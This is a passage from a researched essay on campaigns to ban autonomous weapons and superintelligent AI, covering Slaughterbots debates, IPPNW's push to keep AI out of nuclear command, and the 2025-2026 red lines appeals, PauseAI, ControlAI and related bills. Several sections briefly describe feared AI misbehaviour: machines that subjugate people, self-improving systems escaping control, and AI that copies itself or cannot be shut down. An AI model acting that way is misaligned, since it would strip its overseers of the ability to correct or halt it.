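Human Rights Watch had argued in 2012 that robots would kill the wrong people, but Tegmark was more afraid that they would kill exactly the people they were told to. In a passage that War on the Rocks quotes, he said that if someone could release a million small drones from one truck, they would have a new weapon of mass destruction that could "selectively kill only a prescribed category of people". The 2015 letter also warned that autonomous weapons would be ideal for killing a particular ethnic group.

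The campaign's early case relied heavily on the objection that a robot cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, which better sensors could overcome. The new argument fixed this weakness, because better sensors make a weapon that selects targets by face or ethnicity more dangerous. It also gave powerful countries a selfish reason to want a treaty. The United States, for example, has little to gain from a world in which any small government or militia can buy such a weapon.

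But this was arms control, which Wareham had said Human Rights Watch did not do. The AI researchers brought back much of what the NGOs had cut from the programme of ICRAC, the academics' committee.

Some campaigners were happy to use the new language. A week after the 2015 letter, ICRAC's co-founder Peter Asaro published an article on the coming anniversary of Hiroshima, whose title, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, summarises its argument. Others kept to the older language. In the institute's announcement of *Slaughterbots*, Noel Sharkey asked for "meaningful human control for every attack", while Tegmark talked about bioweapons. The institute's 2018 pledge combined a moral objection to machines that decide to kill with a "powerful pragmatic argument" that such weapons would destabilise countries.

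The weapons campaign hardly mentioned loss of control. The signatories worried about hackers, terrorists and dictators misusing machines. Those who also feared that advanced AI might pursue its own goals mostly didn't mention this to diplomats, presumably because it would have sounded even more like science fiction.

### The case from catastrophic risk

They connected autonomous weapons to human extinction when they spoke to each other. In November 2020 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, wrote for readers who cared about extinction and doubted that autonomous weapons had much to do with it. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (Aguirre, 2020) gave them three reasons to care about these weapons.

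One reason to join the campaign was to set a precedent. Any treaty on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, would require rival powers to give up something they might want for their security. Bodies that work on civilian AI, such as the OECD, leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they get no practice at negotiating these concessions, which are the hardest part. Negotiations over autonomous weapons would provide some. The weapons were unpopular with the public and researchers, and in 2020 few companies made money from them. Aguirre called them the "easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to cooperate.

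The precedent may be a bad one, because six years later governments have not agreed to negotiate a treaty. If this was the easy case, the prospects for the hard one look worse. Aguirre could reasonably answer that diplomats have still gained something useful by learning who objects and why.

Aguirre's next reason was mass killing. He defined a weapon of mass destruction as one with which a single person can kill many others without an army. He assumed that a small armed drone could cost $100 to mass-produce and would succeed half the time, or $200 per death, which he doubled to $400 to cover delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions, after billions for development. The drones would also leave buildings standing and could spare whomever the attacker chose, so Aguirre thought leaders would be more willing to use them.

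His last reason was the risk of escalation. If two navies sent armed drones to patrol the same strait, each would want to know how its own drones would react when the others came close. But an enemy who could also predict this could trick them, so both navies would have a reason to make their drones less predictable. Both would also have a reason to make their drones react faster than an officer could intervene, so a collision could become a battle before anyone had decided to fight.

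Aguirre thought this risk outweighed any lives that robots might save by replacing soldiers. If robots spared 50,000 soldiers in a war, and a nuclear war killed a billion people, the low end of his range, an extra one-in-20,000 chance of nuclear war would cancel the benefit. His argument depends on whether autonomous weapons raise the chance of nuclear war and by how much, and nobody has good evidence about that.

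### Paul Scharre's critique of the film

Paul Scharre, who worked at the think tank CNAS, had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film great propaganda that "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban.

Scharre agreed that engineers could build the drones, but he thought the film's other assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful", in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018). The film assumed that governments would mass-produce the drones to kill civilians, that nobody would find a defence, and that terrorists would get hold of them and be able to organise huge attacks. Scharre wrote that something as simple as chicken wire would stop the drones in the film, and that no treaty would keep the technology from terrorists because anyone could already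 turn a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon.

Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and their colleague Ariel Conn replied point by point, and the 2018 blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* reproduces much of their reply. They pointed out that manufacturers were already mass-producing a small attack drone, the Switchblade, and that American fighter jets had released a swarm of 103 unarmed drones in flight in 2016. They argued that one person could launch thousands of drones once each no longer needed its own pilot. On defences, they noted that British countermeasures against German bombers were at most 1.5 per cent effective after nine months of the Blitz. They added that Islamic State had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, enough for millions of drones if the black market sold them.

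Neither side's example about defences is very good. Chicken wire protects a window but not somebody crossing a square. The British were trying to hit bombers flying high in the dark, whereas a tiny drone has to come within reach of its victim. The reply about money also does not address Scharre's doubt that any government would make millions of these drones to be sold on the black market.

In the last exchange, Scharre accepted that armed groups would launch larger drone attacks. Rebels had just sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and he predicted more attacks, with more autonomy and eventually swarms, but he did not expect them to reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. He traced the disagreement to politics and how institutions react to technology as much as to engineering (Scharre, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, CNAS, 2018).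 That seems right, and his forecast has held up better than the film so far. Armed drones have spread quickly, but the mass killings in the film have not happened.

### Doubts among effective altruists

Many people in AI safety belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Some of them thought the institute was wasting both. After the 2017 letter, Bogosian told the movement in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* not to put effort into a ban. Two years later kbog (2019), evidently the same person, published *On AI weapons*, a longer post on the Effective Altruism Forum. After weighing the effects on wars, soldiers and domestic politics, kbog found no compelling reason to oppose the weapons and thought they might do more good than harm. kbog also thought critics worried too much about accidents and moral dilemmas, and too little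 about who would control the weapons in a domestic struggle for power.

When Aguirre published his case, a critic, evidently the same writer as before, responded in the comments. The critic argued that if the aim was to learn how to build advanced AI safely, a ban would waste a chance to practise, and armies should instead build autonomous weapons to high standards. Aguirre replied that the useful practice lay in agreeing with rivals on what people should never hand over to a machine. He said engineers could learn about safety from defensive and non-lethal systems, which he did not want to ban.

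They also disagreed about whether the swarms were practical. The critic pointed out that a $100 drone flies only about 100 metres, and that drones with a range of a few kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. The critic also argued that a swarm flying at 20 kilometres an hour would take half an hour to travel ten kilometres from its container, and by then people would have heard the explosions and gone indoors. Aguirre answered that the critic was assuming that weapons would never improve and that every soft target would have defences. He was more worried about small states and arms dealers than terrorists, and mentioned the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone.

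The higher price matters less than the critic suggested. At $1,000 a drone, with Aguirre's other assumptions unchanged, killing 100,000 people would cost $400 million. Few terrorist groups could afford that, but many governments could. The objection is therefore stronger against the plot of *Slaughterbots* than against Aguirre's argument about states.

The two disagreed less about soldiers' lives. The critic estimated that if automation cut deaths in wars involving states by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 people over three decades. But the critic accepted that a 10 per cent rise in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this, and that escalation mattered much more than some of the direct effects. The two still disagreed about whether 10 per cent was too pessimistic. The critic also asked how leaders could think weapons so likely to cause escalation were safe to use. One possible answer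 is that leaders misjudge this risk, as they often have with other weapons.

The critic also wondered what anyone had learned from the landmine treaty that would help with AGI. Aguirre thought that treaty was the wrong comparison and preferred the Biological Weapons Convention. Tegmark also preferred the convention, crediting it with a stigma so strong that bioterrorism is now very rare "despite treaty cheating". The cheating deserves more attention than he gave it, because the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after signing and the convention has no system of inspections. That is a worrying weakness in a model for AI, which is also easy to develop in secret.

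A different objection came from people who took military AI seriously but doubted that a UN treaty was the right response. In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, a report for donors from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, Ruhl (2022) argued that much of the danger lay in wars between great powers, including nuclear war. He therefore looked beyond weapons to other military uses of AI, such as early-warning systems, and described the risks of AI-enabled warfare as under-studied and under-funded. He advised donors to pay for research on these risks and for confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to avoid misunderstanding each other. He also advised them to focus on key governments rather than multilateral talks.

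Aguirre shared the fear of escalation but had explicitly set aside AI that only advises people, and he thought measures short of an international agreement would achieve little. The result in Geneva in November 2026 supports Ruhl's side, since 98 governments could not overcome the opposition of two. It is less clear that Washington and Moscow would have agreed on anything more useful by themselves. The ban that campaigners want would not cover a system that wrongly reports incoming missiles, though such a system could do more damage than any swarm.

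Others doubted that drones could threaten all of humanity. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* lists several conditions for a global catastrophe, including drones that cost less than a dollar, defences that lag behind, and slower progress towards AGI than in narrow AI and manufacturing. It concludes that swarms alone are unlikely to end the human race. The condition about AGI looks especially doubtful now because general-purpose AI has improved so quickly.

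### The institute's work in 2025 and 2026

Most of the institute's recent public work is about AI outside the armed forces. It published a statement against developing superintelligence in September 2025, and the next month released polling in which three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI. The Future of Life Institute says that in March 2026 it joined a broad coalition supporting the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which opposes replacing people with machines and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. It also announced that it had begun working that month with Florida's state agencies on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

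The wider field's attention has shifted in the same direction. *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that autonomous weapons have had "comparatively little attention of late" next to superintelligence, even though the case that they are dangerous rests on fewer assumptions about future technology.

The institute has nevertheless continued its weapons work. Tegmark issued a statement on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, and in November the institute called on governments to move the treaty talks to another forum.

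## Nuclear disarmament groups and AI

Ruth Mitchell and Carlos Umaña were leaders of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), the doctors' group that had launched ICAN. In May 2023 they co-wrote an article in *BMJ Global Health* that asked for a halt to work on self-improving general-purpose AI, including AI that is not a weapon. They came to AI from campaigning against nuclear weapons, whereas the founders of the Future of Life Institute were afraid of uncontrollable AI before they joined a campaign against weapons.

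### The doctors' warning of 2023

In *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (2023), Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues treated AI as a public health problem, as IPPNW had long treated weapons. IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 for explaining what nuclear war would do to people, and in the 1990s it published a report on landmines as a "global health crisis". Mitchell chaired its board and co-author Umaña was its co-president, but the article was the work of five individuals, not an official IPPNW statement.

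Three of the dangers they listed come from people misusing AI, according to BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*. Governments and companies can use AI to analyse huge collections of personal data, then watch or manipulate the people in them. The doctors thought this had already helped to subvert elections in Kenya, the United States and France, and counted at least 75 countries besides China that were expanding AI surveillance. Autonomous weapons, cheap enough to mass-produce, could kill "at an industrial scale". AI could also put tens to hundreds of millions of people out of work over the coming decade, which concerned the doctors because unemployment is bad for health.

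The last danger was artificial general intelligence that could improve itself, which could be dangerous even if nobody misused it. Federspiel and colleagues feared that machines much more intelligent than people might harm or subjugate them, "whether deliberately or not", especially once connected to vehicles, robots and weapons. The killer robots campaign had hardly mentioned this kind of loss of control in ten years.

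The paper called for governments to prohibit certain types and uses of AI, and echoed existing calls for a moratorium on developing self-improving AGI. The publisher's press release described a broader moratorium, on "AI research", until governments had regulated the technology properly. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) also reported this broader moratorium, and compared the threat with nuclear weapons in the 1980s.

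IPPNW had called for a moratorium before. In the 1980s it "prescribed" one for nuclear tests, and by its own account its leaders helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to extend the Soviet Union's. But other countries can detect a nuclear test because it shakes the ground, and they have no similar way to detect that a company has let an AI system design its successor. It is also hard to say how much help from AI would count as self-improvement.

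The article's concern has become less speculative since 2023. In *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, Clarke (2026) reports that more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned in July 2026 that they "could be close to automating AI research". They feared AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control it.

### IPPNW turns back to nuclear weapons

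IPPNW did not take up the demand for a moratorium. Its *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), sent a year after the article, concentrated on AI in nuclear command. IPPNW explained that its expertise was in the effects of nuclear weapons, and asked for a "permanent firewall between AI and nuclear weapons".

To support this, IPPNW quoted Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, a company that works on controlling AI. Leahy had told the BBC that whoever involves the fewest humans can act fastest, so rivals hand more and more to machines "until one day we're just not in control anymore". That argument covers companies and economies as well as armies, but IPPNW applied it only to weapons.

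Leahy also spoke at "Autonomous Armageddon", a webinar that IPPNW, ICAN and Pugwash held in January 2025. Other speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, and Terumi Tanaka of Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors. Campaigners against killer robots had similarly gained technical authority from AI researchers.

At its congress in Nagasaki in October 2025, IPPNW set up a working group on AI and the nuclear threat. On its page, the group demands that the nine nuclear-armed states keep AI out of nuclear command and control, and that nobody treat nuclear power as the answer to AI's electricity needs. The page does not mention AGI. IPPNW's list of its own milestones, last updated in December 2025, includes the working group but not the 2023 article. That omission would prove little by itself, but it is consistent with the absence of any demand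 about AGI.

This probably fits Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's argument that campaigners steer new issues towards what they already know. The choice was also defensible, because doctors can speak with authority about burns and radiation sickness but know no more than other educated people about training an AI model safely. However, it makes the article much better evidence of what two of IPPNW's leaders feared in 2023 than of what the organisation campaigned for.

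### How AI could make a nuclear launch more likely

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of satellites, radars, computers and people that detects an attack, informs leaders and transmits their orders. Campaigners worry more about what happens before a person decides than about a government giving a computer permission to fire.

A false warning can start a nuclear war. Suppose a computer checks satellite data for missile launches once a minute and gives a false alarm only once in a million checks. With about 526,000 minutes in a year, it would still give a false alarm roughly every two years. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that almost every alarm would be false, yet the officers on duty would know the computer as nearly always right.

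A missile takes about half an hour to fly from one continent to another, so leaders who plan to launch before it lands have to decide within minutes. If AI speeds up the fighting, or they expect the enemy's AI to act quickly, they may feel they have even less time to check. Under such pressure, people tend to accept a machine's advice. This automation bias also worries critics of human control over conventional weapons. An officer may be formally free to overrule the computer but have no time to find a reason to do so.

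IPPNW's main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 received a warning of incoming American missiles and judged it to be false. IPPNW says he "likely saved human civilization". That may be too strong, because Petrov's job was to report attacks, not to order retaliation, and his superiors might also have had doubts. Still, he correctly doubted a machine's warning, and he might have found that harder if an AI system had combined several sources and given him a fluent explanation.

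An enemy could also feed the system false data. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that many experts, including former military officials, fear such "poisoning". None of these failures requires the AI to have goals of its own. Better alignment might make the system report its uncertainty more accurately, but it would not give a president more time to decide.

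AI could also reduce some nuclear risks. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) says AI could make nuclear forces more efficient in maintenance and planning, but warns that the risks are significant. Software that recognised false alarms sooner would give leaders more time. But nobody can test it on real nuclear attacks, so its makers would have to rely on simulations.

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, also consider second-strike credibility, meaning a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that kept AI out of its own command system might still plan to fire early if AI helped an enemy find its hidden submarines or mobile launchers, because it would fear losing them.

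### Promises of human control over launch

ICAN took up the subject before most governments did. At an early ICAN meeting in Geneva, experts agreed almost unanimously that AI and offensive cyber capabilities would increase the risk of nuclear use, and they doubted there were easy solutions. In November 2023, a few weeks after the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, ICAN's executive director, Melissa Parke, argued that such initiatives did not adequately address AI in nuclear weapons (Parke, 2023). She pointed out that in past nuclear near-misses, somebody had trusted their own judgement over a machine's.

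Some nuclear-armed states have since made pledges that differ in scope. Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons* reports that the United States, Britain and France said only people would decide to use nuclear weapons, and that an American official then urged China and Russia to say the same. China did so jointly with the United States on 16 November 2024. The table compares these pledges with what the UN General Assembly and IPPNW have asked for.

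| Who | What people must control | What AI could still do |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Detect an attack, analyse it and recommend a response |
| France and Britain | All actions "critical to informing and executing" the decision | Help with analysis, as long as people stay involved |
| UN General Assembly | The whole command, control and communications system | Work anywhere in the system under human control and oversight |
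| IPPNW | The use of nuclear weapons, with no AI in command and control | Nothing |

The American and Chinese promise is the easiest to keep, because it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons and lets machines supply the advice. The British and French wording is better on this point because it covers the information a leader receives, which is where false warnings and automation bias would do harm. But a president who had two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation would technically keep both promises, and no outsider can check either one.

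The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control over the entire nuclear command system until nuclear weapons are eliminated, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that prevent AI from initiating a decision to use them. It also describes most of the dangers that campaigners fear, including shorter response times, automation bias and AI hallucinations. The resolution is not binding, and governments put the subject on the agenda again for 2026.

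The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, found that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China abstained, although it had endorsed the same principle a year earlier.

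One likely reason Britain, France and the United States opposed the resolution, despite having promised human control, is that it covers much more than the launch decision. It also includes a statement that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons gives an "absolute guarantee" against their use, which countries that rely on deterrence do not like to endorse. The American delegation did explain its vote against a broader resolution on military AI that autumn. According to Klare, it feared a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, and it may have had similar objections here.

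The resolution on autonomous weapons received 156 votes in the First Committee that autumn, while the one on nuclear command received only 115, even though keeping a computer from starting a nuclear war sounds less controversial. Many governments that are willing to criticise autonomous weapons rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, and some of them probably abstained on the nuclear command resolution for that reason.

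### The scientists' tradition

Scientists have their own tradition of nuclear activism, which relies more on private talks between experts from rival countries than on public stigma. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs have brought such experts together since 1957. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influencing several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

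Pugwash helped found the killer robots campaign and so took up AI in weapons more than a decade before IPPNW's submission on the subject. Its recent statements are broader but less specific. In Pugwash's *Hiroshima Declaration 2025* (2025), participants asked scientists to address the "destabilizing risks" of AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. Karen Hallberg, Pugwash's secretary general, told a conference in July 2026 that AI without effective governance could magnify global risks.

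The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic estimate of how close humanity is to destroying itself. In its January 2024 statement, the Bulletin discussed AI mainly as a source of disinformation and a danger in weapons, and noted that experts disagreed about whether it threatened human existence in other ways. Daniel Holz, who chairs the board that sets the clock, sounded more worried at a press conference in July 2026. "AI is a technology we do not understand," he said, adding that it was developing faster than people could comprehend. His concern goes beyond weapons, though this is a single remark.

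The method of private talks has spread to AI safety more directly. In March 2024 leading Chinese and Western AI researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on "red lines" that AI must not cross. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company executives the next day and discussed existential risks from AI with them. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Future of Life Institute's pledge on autonomous weapons, took part.

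The dialogues closely resemble Pugwash, but it is less certain that Pugwash was their model. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that the researchers recalled in a joint statement how "international scientific and governmental co-ordination" had helped during the Cold War. The magazine Noema explicitly compares the dialogues to Pugwash. The researchers clearly had the nuclear precedent in mind, but anyone who wanted American and Chinese scientists to talk might have arranged a similar meeting.

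### Abolition and arms control at the Vatican

In July 2026, an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war met at Castel Gandolfo, the Pope's summer estate. The campaigners there included both abolitionists, who think a technology is unacceptable and want to get rid of it, and arms controllers, who expect it to stay and try to make it less dangerous. IPPNW had helped to initiate the assembly, and Pugwash was an organising partner. The more than 200 participants included AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

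The abolitionists treated AI as a new reason to abolish nuclear weapons and did not seek to abolish AI itself. James Muller, one of IPPNW's founders, told the assembly that AI would go on merging with nuclear weapons and that nobody could stop it. In *Humanity…must summon the moral courage to prevail*, Muller (2026) said, "The only solution is to eliminate the hardware." According to the Diocese of Hallam's *Melissa Parke*, Parke also used her speech to call for disarmament, dialogue and international law.

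Muller's argument has some merit. Inspectors can count missiles but would struggle to check what software a command centre runs. A country without nuclear weapons also cannot launch them because of a computer error. Abolition would remove nuclear dangers unrelated to AI as well.

It is hard to believe that abolition would be quicker, though. By Muller's figures, about 12,000 nuclear weapons remain after more than forty years of campaigning by IPPNW, while nine governments could decide at any time to keep AI out of their command systems. His claim that nobody can stop the merger is also hard to reconcile with IPPNW's demand for a permanent firewall, which has little point if the merger is inevitable. If the firewall is possible, abolition is not the only solution.

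Arms controllers assume that nuclear weapons will be around for some time. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group published a *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, which combines a prohibition on offensive AI capabilities with voluntary national measures and a political declaration. The Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for the nuclear ban treaty, was now also advising governments on how to use AI responsibly alongside nuclear weapons. It is reasonable to want both a ban and rules for using AI in the meantime, since even a successful ban would take years.

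The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's Rome Declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), combines the two positions. Its signatories want a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. In the meantime, they want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, so that people keep "meaningful human control", which is Article 36's phrase. "Reckless" leaves room for careful integration, so on this point the signatories ask for less than IPPNW does.

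They asked for much more on AI in general. They said nobody should start fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, without the means to monitor and halt it. They asked governments and companies to use verification and evaluations to make possible a "coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI. They also wanted developers to keep AI aligned with humanity's interests and accept liability when their models depart from published principles. The previous year's assembly in Chicago had dealt with nuclear war, but its declaration also called for more dialogue between states about AI.

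These are arms control measures, applied this time to AI itself. They resemble limits on missiles more than the ban on landmines, because they allow the technology to continue under conditions that others can check. The 2023 demand was stricter, since it would have stopped work on self-improving AGI until regulation was in place. It is unclear who proposed the new clauses. Participants from AI companies may have contributed, but so may the scientists, who have negotiated over inspections since the Cold War.

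IPPNW gave little publicity to the slowdown and the limit on self-improvement. Its press release, *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), quoted the declaration on eliminating nuclear weapons and warned about AI in nuclear command, but mentioned neither. It also quoted Ruth Mitchell, still chair of the board, who three years earlier had signed a call to stop building AI. She said that AI was already entering nuclear weapons systems and that this could not be reversed, so "we must eliminate nuclear weapons".

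## Campaigns against superintelligence that borrow from weapons bans

IPPNW returned to campaigning on nuclear weapons, but other groups have taken up the demand to stop building the most advanced AI. Two public appeals appeared about a month apart in autumn 2025, and two organisations, PauseAI and ControlAI, campaign on the issue full time. All four call for governments to ban something outright, as the landmine campaigners did. They have borrowed less of the landmine campaigners' method than that similarity suggests, and some of what they did borrow is poorly suited to AI.

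### The two appeals of 2025

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Red lines are uses of AI, or actions by AI systems, that are prohibited under all circumstances. The call urges governments to agree on them, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, along with over 90 organisations. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reports that staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but their chief executives did not.

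The call's website gives examples of red lines, but the call doesn't commit anyone to a particular one. The examples include letting AI decide on a nuclear launch and using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control. Others concern AI that copies or significantly improves itself without permission, and AI that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

The text warns that it will become harder "to exert meaningful human control" over AI, borrowing Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control". The organisers deliberately emphasised the loss of human control, which they found was more concrete for policymakers. They left out the word "extinction" because they thought it would stop most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. Article 36's phrase was so common by 2025 that the organisers may not have taken it directly from the weapons debate,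 but they used it for much the same purpose as Richard Moyes had, to bring together people who disagreed about the details.

The Future of Life Institute published the other appeal, its *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed it, including 5,000 through another group's petition. The signatories include Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

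Stuart Russell, who signed both appeals, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The distinction is reasonable, because the landmine treaty does not let governments resume using mines if someone makes them safe. But the statement would have the same effect as a ban for as long as nobody can meet the two conditions.

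People already confuse the two appeals. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a speaker who had joined the red lines call said it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus and public support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Those are the terms of the institute's statement, whereas the organisers of the red lines call say that it endorses no specific red line.

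### PauseAI, ControlAI and the bills of 2026

PauseAI, which organises protests outside AI companies, wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI (2024) applied this to systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. PauseAI (2025) dropped the comparison but kept two numerical limits: a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. The treaty would also cover any system that its developers expected to score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. An international agency would have to approve large training runs and the release of new models.

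ControlAI concentrates on legislators. In Britain, its *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that about three full-time advisers had persuaded 125 British politicians to sign within sixteen months, starting with no contacts. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, has been leading the effort in London, reports Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

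That is an impressive number for three people, but the politicians signed a request for regulation, and ControlAI wants a prohibition. Its Canadian statement is more explicit and asks Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. Ronald Reagan made that phrase famous in his nuclear talks with the Soviet Union. The German version of the statement still includes the sentence about what Canada should do.

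*ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. ControlAI also drafted a law, the *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict its precursors, and put Britain on a path to leading international negotiations. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

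A bill in the US Senate the same month went further. It would set up an agency to monitor advanced AI and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders's office compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban.

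The developers who warned in July 2026 that they might soon automate AI research used the same statement to ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing it. Clarke calls the request vague. It doesn't specify when anyone should use the tools to slow down.

The red lines organisers have held six workshops in five countries and talked to diplomats from more than twenty. They hoped that by the end of 2026 either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing governments would announce them. With less than a month left, neither looks likely.

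### Who came over from disarmament

The obvious people to look for are Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when it won the Nobel Peace Prize; Jody Williams, who coordinated the landmine campaign; and Ahmet Üzümcü, who headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

Fihn signed the statement on superintelligence, and Hardin lists her among its Nobel laureates. Üzümcü signed the red lines call, whose website quotes him on the need to prevent AI from doing "serious and potentially irreversible damages to humanity". The red lines call does not list Williams by name, and nothing indicates that she signed the superintelligence statement, though it has so many signatures that this is hard to rule out. She spoke at the Nobel laureates' assembly at Castel Gandolfo in July 2026. ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* places her on a panel about the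 moral challenges of AI and war. The assembly's declaration called for a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI.

The campaigns also have less obvious links through individual people and organisations. Peace Movement Aotearoa, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen count among the founders of the killer robots campaign, signed the red lines call as an organisation. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary who later worked for nuclear disarmament, supports ControlAI. Connor Leahy, who spoke at the doctors' webinar on AI and nuclear weapons, testified at Canadian parliamentary hearings that Andrea credits to ControlAI's work. The Future of Life Institute is the closest link, since it campaigned for bans on nuclear and autonomous weapons years before it published its statement.

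Most of this evidence is signatures and speeches. It shows that some disarmament leaders agree with the demands, but not that anyone who ran the landmine or nuclear ban campaigns has helped to run, advise or fund the new ones. By contrast, Steve Goose, Mary Wareham and Moyes brought the old method with them to the killer robots campaign. The superintelligence campaigners seem to have learned most of their method from history.

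When the red lines call launched in September 2025, its website cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the agreement to protect the ozone layer and a UN declaration on human cloning to show that red lines were possible. The organisers later added the bans on chemical weapons, landmines and nuclear weapons. They now cite the landmine and nuclear bans as proof that middle-sized countries and campaigners can produce a binding treaty when the largest military powers refuse to join. The landmine treaty is therefore very unlikely to have been the call's original inspiration.

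The precedents in PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* include the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, the ozone agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on weapons of mass destruction in space, all of which great powers joined. The document doesn't mention landmines.

Other similarities may be coincidence. ControlAI asks Canada to lead, as Canada did on landmines, but has made similar requests in other countries. The red lines call has a 2026 deadline, as does the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The organisers of the red lines call say they chose the date because of how fast AI is improving, and there is no evidence that they copied it from the Secretary-General.

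### A ban built on stigma or a system of inspection

Campaigners who compare AI to nuclear weapons may have either of two very different arrangements in mind. One is the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, which countries without the weapons wrote in the hope that stigma would change the behavior of countries that had them. Such a treaty can begin as soon as enough governments are willing.

The other is inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not secretly turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The great powers wanted this system because it kept other countries from getting the bomb, and it would achieve little without their support.

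| Proposal | Who has to take part at the start | Closest nuclear model |
|---|---|---|
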